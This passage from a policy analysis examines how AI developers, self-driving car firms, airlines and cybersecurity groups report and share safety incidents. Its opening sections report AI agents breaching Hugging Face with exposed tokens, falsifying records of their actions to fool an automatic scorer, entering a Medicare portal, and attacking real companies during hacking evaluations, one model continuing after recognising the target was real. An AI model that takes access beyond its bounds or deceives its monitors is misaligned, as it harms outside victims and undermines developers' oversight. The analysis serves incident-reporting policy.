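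OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, but the published report quotes only extracts. Other developers can learn from these how the agents reasoned, but there are too few to train a monitoring system on. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, and it cited intellectual property when it removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model behind most of the attack. A rival would need that context to judge whether its own training might produce similar behaviour. OpenAI provided some of it in its own report, where it explained that it had trained the model to persist and to work with other agents.

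OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training. Nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The investigation also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to improve them, and the investigators could not run the research model themselves. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires being able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour.

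Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they had too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze it. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. Competitors should therefore treat the report's account of individual agents as provisional.

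### Whether the law would have carried the warning

KQED's view that California did not require a report depends partly on the clause about deceiving a developer's controls or monitoring. The August reports bear on whether that clause applies. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified records of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, mostly in small experiments. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These two accounts may concern different logs. The agents also seemed to be trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people, and lawyers could dispute whether a scorer counts as monitoring.

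If the clause applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report to California was due by 4 August. If the discovery of 5 July counted, the report was due by 20 July. Rivals would not have seen the report in either case, but they could read OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. The attack may also have required a confidential report under the European code, although most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

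An earlier warning to Hugging Face might have made the attack harder, although this is an inference. On 26 May, agents used six Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords, after their owners had accidentally exposed them online. If OpenAI had noticed this and told Hugging Face in June, Hugging Face might have searched its public datasets for other exposed tokens. On 10 July, an agent found 14 in one of those datasets and shared them with the other agents. But those tokens may not have been in the dataset in June, and the agents had so many other methods that they could have found another way in.

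OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The investigators did not check this claim because safeguards were outside their scope.

### Faulty tests by a shared evaluator

The incidents that Anthropic found in July had occurred in tests run with Irregular, an Israeli company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models. Its clients include several competing developers. In a typical exercise, a model must break into the simulated network of an invented company and retrieve secret information. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but Irregular's test machines were connected. When the models came across real companies, they mostly took them for part of the exercise and attacked them.

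Irregular was involved in the disclosed test failures at all three companies, and in a separate case at OpenAI. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also links Irregular to the Hugging Face breach. That seems to confuse two incidents, because OpenAI's technical report places the breach in OpenAI's own test environment. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* treats the OpenAI case involving Irregular as a separate incident, which the company reported on 4 August.

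| Developer | When the breaches happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI, separate case | No published date | Late July, according to Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | No published date | Late July, from Irregular | By 6 August |
| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |

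On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three companies that its models had attacked. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, Irregular said that Anthropic discovered the problem first. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), a spokesperson for Irregular said that the company had notified all the "relevant labs" in late July. If Irregular first heard of the problem on 27 July, it informed its other affected clients within about four days.

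No reporting law would have gotten the warning to them. Irregular could also tell each client what its own model had done without sharing a competitor's transcripts, and a confidentiality clause is less of an obstacle to that kind of warning. Embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to do the same, but only if their contracts let them work for both companies or share information about faults in the tests themselves.

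However, sharing an evaluator exposed several developers to the same fault. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations about internet access. If each developer had used a different evaluator, one evaluator's mistake would have affected fewer models, but the other developers would have been less likely to hear about it.

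Irregular was much slower to inform the public. On 7 August it declined to tell Martin (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026) whether the fault had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular later said it had already notified Google by then. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) notes that the post-mortem Irregular published on 14 August did not give the total number of attacks on real systems.

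Developers that did not use Irregular had only the public record, so they would have had less reason than Irregular's clients to check their own tests. After Anthropic's announcement, Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. That was reasonable on the public evidence, but Irregular knew of more cases.

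The developers also released very different amounts of information. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and described three incidents in detail. In the most serious, a model took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's database. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of that attack and withheld the other transcripts to protect the victims. Meta said it would publish a full report once it had established the facts.

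Google confirmed its three incidents only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Constantin (2026) notes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Google was the last of the four developers to disclose. According to The Irish Times, Google told the Guardian that it had not considered public disclosure necessary because its model had not damaged the companies, and that it had made sure all three knew. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that Google notified authorities, but does not say which authorities or when.

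Google's reason does not account for what other developers can learn from a harmless incident. Google says its model stopped in all three cases when it realised that the targets were real. Anthropic's newest model did the same, but its older Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that a system was real. A developer whose models behave like Opus 4.7 would want to know what made the others stop, which Google's brief statement does not explain.

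### Whether an earlier warning could have helped

Irregular says that the same fault caused the incidents at Google and the other developers. Anthropic's first incidents occurred in April and Google's in May. If Anthropic or Irregular had noticed the April incidents immediately, and Irregular had disconnected its test machines from the internet for every client, the attacks by Google's model would probably not have happened. This inference depends on the exact dates, because an incident in late April would have left little time before a test in early May.

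In one of Anthropic's tests and one of Google's, the model attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented one in the test. The two developers may have used the same exercise, though neither has named the company. If the exercise was the same, a warning about the company's name might have prevented one of Google's breaches.

But nobody could have sent such a warning in April, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Once Anthropic looked, it found all three incidents within about a day. A duty to share incident records would have made no difference unless it had also led somebody to read the logs.

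OpenAI could have given its competitors an earlier reason to read them by reporting at the end of May that agents had reached the internet from supposedly closed training runs. If Anthropic had then responded as quickly as it did in July, it would have found its April incidents in early June, and Irregular could have fixed the fault about seven weeks sooner. That would have been too late for Google's incidents in May, but it could have prevented any in June or July. This too is an inference, since Anthropic might have taken a report of a few odd training runs less seriously than news of an attack on a well-known company.

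The laws in force in California probably did not require developers to report these test failures. The known attacks did not kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic damage, and a model that believes it is in a simulation is not obviously deceiving its developer. The attack on a production database in the Anthropic incident might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, depending on how the AI Office judges its severity.

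Even if California's law had applied, it would have done little to inform competitors. Anthropic's report would have been due by 8 August, after the company had told the public and Irregular had notified its clients. Google's would have been due by mid-August, about five weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incidents, so the state would have learned of them sooner, but competitors would not have.

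### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal in June 2026. OpenAI knew about the intrusion in August and reported it to the government in September. Going by the months alone, OpenAI took between one and three months to find out about the intrusion, and then between a day and two months to report it.

On 28 July OpenAI announced that its review of the Hugging Face breach was finding cases in which its models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. It said it would continue to notify the owners of those services directly. OpenAI may have found the Medicare intrusion in the same review, though the only evidence for this is the timing. If so, it was already notifying other victims when it found the intrusion, and a delay of several weeks would be hard to explain. The 26 August technical report on the Hugging Face incident does not mention the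 portal.

California's law would not have required a report just because agents had entered the portal. If the agents saw patients' records, privacy law might have required somebody to notify the patients or a privacy regulator, but that notice would not have gone to other developers.

An immediate report in August could not have prevented the June intrusion, but it might have allowed the government to secure the portal sooner and check whether anyone else had entered the same way. Other developers could have searched their own logs for visits to the portal, but only if OpenAI or the government had told them what to look for. These are also inferences, and how much they matter depends on whether the weakness was still open in August and whether other companies' agents had any reason to visit the site.

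## Interviews and crash reports from self-driving car companies

Like AI developers, companies that build self-driving cars compete using machine-learning systems, and their most valuable safety data are records of rare failures. A test car may drive for months before it meets a person lying in the road, and only the company that records the event can train its system on it. The US government has required these companies to report crashes since 2021, several years before AI developers had any similar duty.

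Police, victims and passers-by see a crash on a public road, whereas an AI agent's escape from a test may have no witnesses outside the company. A recording of a crash is also much less useful to a criminal than a working jailbreak, so self-driving companies have one less reason than AI developers to keep their records secret. If they refuse to share them, the cause is more likely to be competition, cost or liability.

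### Twelve interviews

Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, asked why self-driving car companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. In 2023 they interviewed 12 people from 12 organisations by video for 50 to 90 minutes each. Six worked for traditional carmakers or suppliers and six for organisations that specialise in automated driving. Most were engineers, researchers or managers, and three had academic affiliations. The researchers asked the interviewees how they handled safety data, what they thought of sharing it and what they would change. Two researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

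The interviewees already believed sharing would help. One complained that test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area kept collecting the same data on the same streets. They also thought companies could overcome the obstacles earlier research had emphasised. For example, most already blurred faces to protect privacy, and they had ways to reduce the volume of recordings. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may sometimes be an excuse for not sharing.

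The interviewees worried more that the data would reveal how their companies designed cars. One team had learned to search its recordings for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist often ends up there after a collision. A rival that received the selected recordings could work out the search rule. Recordings could also expose a company's unreleased sensors and software, the situations in which its system failed, and evidence about who was legally responsible for a crash.

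Finding the dangerous moments was expensive too. Near misses aren't labelled in raw recordings, and one interviewee said there was no easy way to look up the 20 situations a vehicle had struggled with most. Another described a labelling department of 600 to 700 people. As with a red-team corpus, companies might be less willing to build such a collection if they had to share it for free.

Many interviewees believed their own company was ahead in some part of this work, though they accepted that no company was ahead in everything. This may explain why the companies didn't trade data. Economic models predict more sharing between firms with similar amounts of data, but a company that thinks its data are the best will expect to lose from an equal exchange. No interviewee reported using safety-critical data from outside their company to design cars.

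### Separating the data from the design

Sandhaus and colleagues propose ways to share a dangerous situation without revealing the design knowledge in the original recording. Companies could add crash-prone scenes to a common simulator. One company might specify the road layout, the lighting and the movements of a cyclist who falls in front of a turning van. A rival could then run its own software through the scene without seeing the first company's sensor data or how its car responded. Similarly, an AI developer could rebuild the test environment that an agent escaped from and share it, but keep the agent's transcripts and the model private.

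One interviewee's company was working on federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model on their own data without exchanging it. This keeps the recordings private, but it also prevents a rival's engineers from examining individual failures.

Sandhaus and colleagues also suggest that universities act as intermediaries, receiving limited data for particular safety purposes and publishing datasets that others can use to check the results. Several interviewees preferred this to dealing with competitors directly, because it would improve their company's reputation and reveal less to rivals. Their other proposals include common safety tests, payments towards the cost of preparing data, and laws that require companies to share essential safety knowledge but let them keep competitive design insights private. The researchers did not test any of these proposals.

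Twelve interviews can uncover reasons that outsiders had missed and explain how they affect daily work, but they cannot establish how common each reason is across the industry. The researchers found participants through personal contacts because companies' secrecy made open recruitment difficult. They acknowledge that these people may be unusually willing to talk, and they describe the sample as Western. Most interviewees worked with the data and may not have had the authority to release them. A company's lawyers might have ranked liability as the main reason. The study therefore makes a good case that design secrecy is a serious barrier, but the evidence is too weak to support its claim to have found the root cause.

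### The crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued its crash-reporting order in June 2021. It served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving under at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require a human driver to keep watching the road.

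The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a qualifying crash on a public road if either kind of system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car | Report | Report | 5 days after the company learns of it |
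| A vehicle needs towing | Report | No report for this reason alone | 5 days |
| Less serious crash with expected damage above $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the following month |
| Less serious crash with lower damage, if the automated vehicle hit another vehicle or object or was the only vehicle involved | Report | No report | 15th of the following month |

The deadline starts when the company receives information about the crash from any source, even an unverified news story or customer complaint, so it cannot gain time by delaying its investigation. A violation can cost up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. These penalties are a much stronger threat than the $1 million per violation in California's AI law.

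NHTSA has relaxed the deadlines since 2021. Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) describes an earlier rule that required a report within one day and an update after ten days. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes the 2023 amendment, which introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes. In 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for the most serious crashes to five days and moved the others to monthly reports with a damage threshold. Companies also no longer have to file scheduled updates when they have nothing new to add, or report a crash that another company has already reported unless they have different information.

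Before these changes, in late 2024, President-elect Trump's transition team recommended repealing the duty altogether and called the data collection excessive, according to a Reuters report that Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* summarises. The amended order runs for three years from its issue in April 2025.

### What NHTSA publishes

NHTSA puts the reports online as spreadsheets, which it plans to update monthly. The reports name the company and the vehicle model, and include the month, the road conditions, what the vehicle hit and a written account of the crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency removes personal information and that companies may claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating within the conditions its designers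 intended, and the written account.

NHTSA publishes crash reports that name the company, so a rival can read about a competitor's crash. The AI incident laws in California, New York and Illinois do not allow this. NHTSA justifies publication partly by noting that police forces and public databases already make this kind of crash information widely available. That argument would be weaker for an AI incident inside a developer's own network, because police do not write reports on such incidents.

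Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 3,773 filings on automated driving systems for crashes up to August 2026. Level 2 crashes are in a separate file. He removed the many updates and duplicates, crashes in car parks, and crashes in which nobody had verified that the system was in use, which left 2,668 distinct incidents. Only 15 of these incidents had written accounts too short to analyse, so companies seem to have rarely withheld the whole account.

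### Investigations, recalls and studies

NHTSA uses the reports to decide which crashes to examine further. It can then inspect vehicles, demand more information, open a defect investigation or seek a recall. Engadget noted that by late 2024 the data had contributed to investigations of crashes involving six companies, including Tesla and General Motors' robotaxi business Cruise. An investigation may give NHTSA data missing from the public spreadsheet, but the agency doesn't pass them to the company's rivals.

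It is less clear whether crash reports lead to recalls. In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles after some had driven through construction zones at speed. Stillman reports the recall in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* but does not attribute it to the crash reports. Regulators could have learned of the problem from videos or complaints.

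On 8 July 2026 NHTSA also warned developers across the driverless-car industry about cars that had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The crash-reporting order alone would not have required a company to report a car that blocked an ambulance without hitting anything, so NHTSA probably learned of at least some of these incidents from other sources.

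Researchers have used the reports to compare automated cars with human drivers. Jang cites a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues, who examined 7.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. They found that police-reported crashes were 55 per cent less frequent than the human benchmark, and crashes with reported injuries were 80 per cent less frequent. A 2026 analysis by Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were involved in police-reportable crashes 68 per cent less often than human drivers in the same areas and years. The researchers needed Waymo's mileage as well as its crash reports to calculate these rates.

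Jang's own study needed no mileage data because he compared the mix of crash types, not how often crashes happened. He matched crashes of driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-recorded crashes. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 19 to 56 per cent as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes he counted. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. That figure would overstate their safety if the way they brake causes others to hit them. The study also cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

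It also revealed problems with the reports. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, but Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who searched only for "None" in those years would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Operators also tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even after minor damage, so a tow does not reliably indicate a serious crash. Companies recorded similar events differently even though they used the same form, and AI developers who plan common incident reports could face the same problem.

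The company's staff write the accounts. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Jang had a language model read the accounts, and it identified only seven of these cases, which he attributes to the way operators describe their crashes. A competitor that relied on the text alone could misunderstand what the car had done.

The spreadsheets also contain no video, radar or other sensor recordings, so a rival cannot train a driving system on them as it could on the original data. The rival could build a rough simulation from a written account, as researchers have done with police reports, but it would have to guess how the vehicles moved second by second.

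### Equal counts and unequal risk

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many automated vehicles they operate or how far the vehicles travel, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the crash reports alone. If two fleets each report 20 crashes in a year, but fleet A drove 10 million miles and fleet B drove 2 million, B's crash rate is five times as high as A's.

Even the rates may be misleading. Suppose A drives in quiet suburbs, where human drivers have 1 comparable crash per million miles, and B drives in a city centre, where they have 12. A then crashes twice as often as humans on the same roads, and B slightly less often. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that a fair comparison must account for both distance and driving conditions. They also note that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference in rare, severe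 outcomes.

California's experience shows that requiring companies to report mileage would not be enough. Companies testing there had to report their mileage and their "disengagements", the times when the automated system stopped driving or a person took over. But the companies chose different routes and testing strategies, and the state agency that collected the reports did not present them as a comparison between companies.

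A third distortion arises because companies have to report only the crashes they learn about, and NHTSA does not require them to look for further details. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit data immediately may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. By late 2024, Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes, including 40 of the 45 fatal ones in the data. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Reuters that Tesla had more cars with driver assistance on the road and collected more real-time data than other companies. Both could partly explain its high count. The rule gives carmakers some reason to learn less about crashes, although a robotaxi operator could hardly run its service without detailed data from its cars.

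*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates Waymo's mileage from totals the company announced at various dates. This method works only for companies that publish such totals, and companies with good safety records may be more willing to publish them.

Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness. Anthropic's models attacked real companies three times, or about once in every 47,000 test runs. Google's models also did so three times, but without a count of Google's test runs, nobody can tell whose models did this more often. A fair comparison would also require runs with similar tasks and internet access.

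### Datasets released by choice

Companies and researchers have also published driving data voluntarily, and some of these datasets contain the sensor recordings that the crash reports lack. But Sandhaus and colleagues cite reviews that found the data shared by the industry is mostly of everyday driving. In their own survey of public sources, they list no dataset of real safety-critical events from automated test vehicles.

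Researchers have had to find substitutes. Some collect footage of near-crashes from dashboard cameras in cars with human drivers, and others add unexpected objects to simulated roads. CODA, a public dataset, contains unusual objects and situations from real roads. The CODA research found that object detectors' performance could drop to 12.8 per cent on a measure of how many objects they find. This suggests that ordinary driving data leave dangerous gaps, but CODA does not record how automated cars crashed.

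| | Crash reports under the order | Voluntary driving datasets | A company's internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of automated cars | Yes, above the thresholds | Rarely | Yes, if the company detects them |
| Near misses | No | Mainly human drivers or simulations | Yes, if staff find them |
| Sensor recordings | No | Often | Yes |
| Available to rivals | Yes, with some redactions | Yes | No |

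A rival can read about crashes in the compulsory reports and train on ordinary driving from the voluntary datasets, but neither source includes recordings of the crashes. Companies have had several years to share these recordings voluntarily and have not done so. NHTSA's reporting order doesn't make them available either, because the agency designed it to find defective vehicles, not to supply training data.

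Two federal plans from July 2026 might help. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for "national data-sharing initiatives" as part of safety oversight, Mondaq reported. NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project in which experts and companies will gather data to develop performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). The project resembles the interview study's proposal for common tests, since companies could contribute dangerous scenes without giving competitors the original recordings. Neither announcement committed companies to sharing crash recordings with one another.

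## Voluntary and mandatory reporting in aviation and cybersecurity

Since the 1970s, US airlines have had to report accidents and have also reported near misses voluntarily. Companies have exchanged warnings about computer attacks since the late 1990s. Both fields have had much longer than self-driving car companies to learn what makes people report mistakes and whether competitors can use the reports.

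### A warning that reached one airline

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. The crew reported the incident to United's internal safety programme, and United warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn pilots at TWA.

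The United crew's report led to a fix at United but not at other airlines. United probably had a motive to warn its rivals, because a rival's crash can frighten passengers away from flying altogether, but no good channel for doing so.

In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, created the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that safety warnings could reach the whole industry. It asked the space agency NASA to run the system. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the FAA recognised that people would not trust a reporting programme run by the body that could punish them.

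### Accident reports and confidential reports

The law requires aircraft operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately of an accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. They may also have to file follow-up reports, as CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains. The NTSB investigates with technical help from the companies involved and publishes its findings, so any airline can read the cause of a competitor's crash. Courts cannot admit the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings.

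NASA's system collects reports of events that fall short of an accident. Most come from people who work in aviation, such as pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA removes their names before it shares any information. Under FAA policy, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. Even when the protection applies, the FAA can still record the violation.

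A pilot therefore has a personal reason to report, even if the report helps only other people. California, New York and Illinois offer AI developers no such protection. An AI developer that reports an accident may also lose customers as well as face a penalty, a risk that a pilot, as an individual, doesn't have. The closest equivalent to pilot reporting in AI would be a channel for a developer's employees.

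Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) rose from about 400 a month at first to 106,087 in 2023, or about 8,800 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*, has since given figures of more than 10,000 reports a month and more than 2.3 million in total.

When a report reveals a hazard, NASA's staff can send an alert notice to whoever can correct it. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) projected about 243 notices for that year, or roughly one for every 440 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on a notice, so the number of notices does not measure how many hazards were removed.

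Reading the reports takes more effort than collecting them. In an older InvestigateWest article, the system's director said that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days, but that staff fully processed only 20 per cent. Full processing meant contacting the person who filed the report, summarising it and adding it to the public database. The budget had not risen since 1997. If the same share applied in 2023, staff would have fully processed about 21,000 of that year's roughly 106,000 reports.

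### Pooled airline data

Flight recorders capture events that pilots do not notice and so cannot report. Since 2007 US airlines have pooled recorder data and employees' reports in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds and analyses the data. The airlines and the FAA jointly decide what MITRE may study, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish the airlines.

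An airline can compare its record with an anonymous industry average, but it cannot look up a named competitor. Suppose its crews get four terrain warnings per thousand landings at one airport, and the industry average there is two. The airline then knows to examine how its crews fly that approach. If all airlines get four, the approach itself may need to change.

A neutral body could give AI developers the same kind of answer, for example by telling each one how often its agents get past network restrictions compared with the average. The developers would first have to count such events in the same way. Even Waymo and Cruise did not do this when reporting on a common government form. The body would also need enough members, because if only two developers contributed, each could work out the other's figure from the average and its own.

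Charter airlines have a smaller voluntary programme. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports on 1,458 events in 2025, fewer than the year before. The foundation takes the decline as a sign that its members have become safer, but it also plans to check for "Reporting Fatigue". A general weakness of voluntary reports as a measure of safety is that their number can fall for either reason.

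Even good safety data may not lead anyone to act. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB reported that March that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had access to this information before the crash, but officials had not closed the helicopter route that passed beneath one of the approaches.

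### Why the fall in accidents is hard to explain

Flying has become much safer since these systems began. The FAA says that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. It credits a joint government and industry safety team, which used accident and incident data to choose its priorities, along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. The Air Charter Safety Foundation says that accidents in both commercial and private flying have declined over the past 20 years while flight hours have risen, but its overview gives no figures.

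The timing makes it hard to attribute the fall in the accident rate to reporting alone. NASA's system was more than 20 years old in 1998, and the airlines' pool opened only a year before the end of the period. Airlines had also installed equipment that warns pilots of high ground and other aircraft, and they had improved training. Reports may have helped them decide what to install or teach, so reporting may deserve part of the credit, but nobody can determine how much from the accident rate alone.

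NASA's system also lacks a good comparison group because it opened to the whole country at once. Airlines joined the pool at different times, so a researcher could compare them before and after joining, but fatal crashes are too rare for this to work well. The 2025 collision ended almost 16 years without a major fatal crash of a US passenger airline, and one crash more or less would completely change an airline's record. Terrain warnings or near collisions would be a better measure if they came from recorders rather than voluntary reports, which may increase just because an airline joined a reporting programme.

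### Sharing centres in cybersecurity

Companies mostly began by sharing information about computer attacks voluntarily. A 1998 presidential directive authorised Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), private non-profit bodies that collect reports from companies in one industry, analyse them and send out warnings. Some ISACs let members report anonymously.

*Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, a 2015 Congressional Research Service analysis, describes very uneven participation in cybersecurity information-sharing centres. The food industry's centre closed because companies shared too little, while virtually every registered electricity provider belonged to the electricity centre. In banking, New York State found that 60 per cent of large organisations and 25 per cent of small ones belonged to the financial sector's centre, FS-ISAC.

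Electricity suppliers often serve separate areas, so a supplier may lose few customers by helping another. That could explain some of the difference, but suppliers also have a reason to join because the body that runs the electricity centre sets the industry's reliability standards. Price alone probably does not explain why small banks stayed out. Full FS-ISAC membership cost $49,950 a year, but there was a free tier with limited benefits. A small bank may have nobody with the time to act on the warnings.

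Companies worry that disclosing a breach will drive away customers and investors. The Congressional Research Service cites some evidence that they exaggerate the danger. The retailer Target's share price rose 19 per cent in the three months after its large breach became public in December 2013, while Costco's rose 9 per cent and Walmart's and Best Buy's fell. One company's share price is weak evidence, since many other things affect it.

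Liu, Zafar and Au (2013) argue in *Rethinking FS-ISAC* that the centre has failed to get its members to share information because of poor incentives. They cite Heartland, a card-payment company that in January 2009 disclosed a breach very similar to one the retailer TJX had reported in 2007. Both companies belonged to FS-ISAC, and Liu, Zafar and Au think Heartland would have been more careful if it had known how TJX's mistakes came about.

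Better information might have helped Heartland, but Home Depot's experience suggests that a company can hear of a competitor's breach and still not protect itself in time. The Congressional Research Service notes that the broad outline of the attack on Target had been widely discussed, yet Home Depot later suffered a similar one.

### Insurance as a reward for sharing

Liu and colleagues model two financial firms that split a fixed security budget between technology and membership of the centre. Each firm decides how much of its security information to share. The centre then sets the fees and sends processed warnings to both firms. Under typical membership rules, the model predicts that some firms will take information without contributing, or that none will share, as other models of free riding predict.

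One proposed remedy is to add insurance to membership, so that the centre both rewards sharing and compensates members that suffer a breach. An example with invented figures shows why a reward might be needed. Suppose each of two firms loses 2 by sharing, in effort and competitive advantage, and gains 3 when the other shares. Whatever the other does, each firm is better off by 2 if it withholds its information, so neither shares, even though each would gain 1 if both did.

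Now suppose the centre raises each firm's fee by 2.5 and uses the money to give insurance cover worth 2.5 to each firm that shares. If both share, each still gains 1. A firm that withholds while the other shares gains only 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If the other firm withholds, a firm loses 2 by sharing and 2.5 by withholding. Each firm therefore does better by sharing, whatever the other does.

Liu and colleagues also propose payments between members, because some have more to lose than others. Suppose sharing firm A's information costs A 4 and saves firm B 5, while sharing B's information costs B 2 and saves A 3. If both share, A loses 1 and B gains 3, so any payment from B to A between 1 and 3 leaves both better off.

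The plan was tested in a simulation of breach losses, not with real members. The centre would also have to detect when a firm withheld its most useful records, and Colin-Mourre and colleagues' contract provides no way to do that either.

### The 2015 Act and its repeated expiry

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of the legal risk of sharing but does not require companies to share anything. According to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the Act protects private companies from liability if they follow the established procedures. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) adds that the Act provides an antitrust exemption,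 protects lawyers' confidential advice, keeps commercial information given to the government confidential and overrides conflicting state laws.

The Act's protection was temporary from the start and first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that autumn until the end of January 2026, then let it lapse for a few days before extending it to September and later to 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate has not begun debating its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on free speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports. At the end of November, Congress had not agreed on the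 stopgap funding law that could include another short extension, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

The first lapse was a rough test of whether the protection affects sharing. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the lapse seemed to have a limited effect. However, Cybersecurity Dive wrote that companies that had stopped sharing might not resume for an extension of only two months. Companies that continued may have expected Congress to renew the protection retroactively, which it did in February, according to Wiley Rein. A permanent end to the Act could therefore reduce sharing more than the lapse did.

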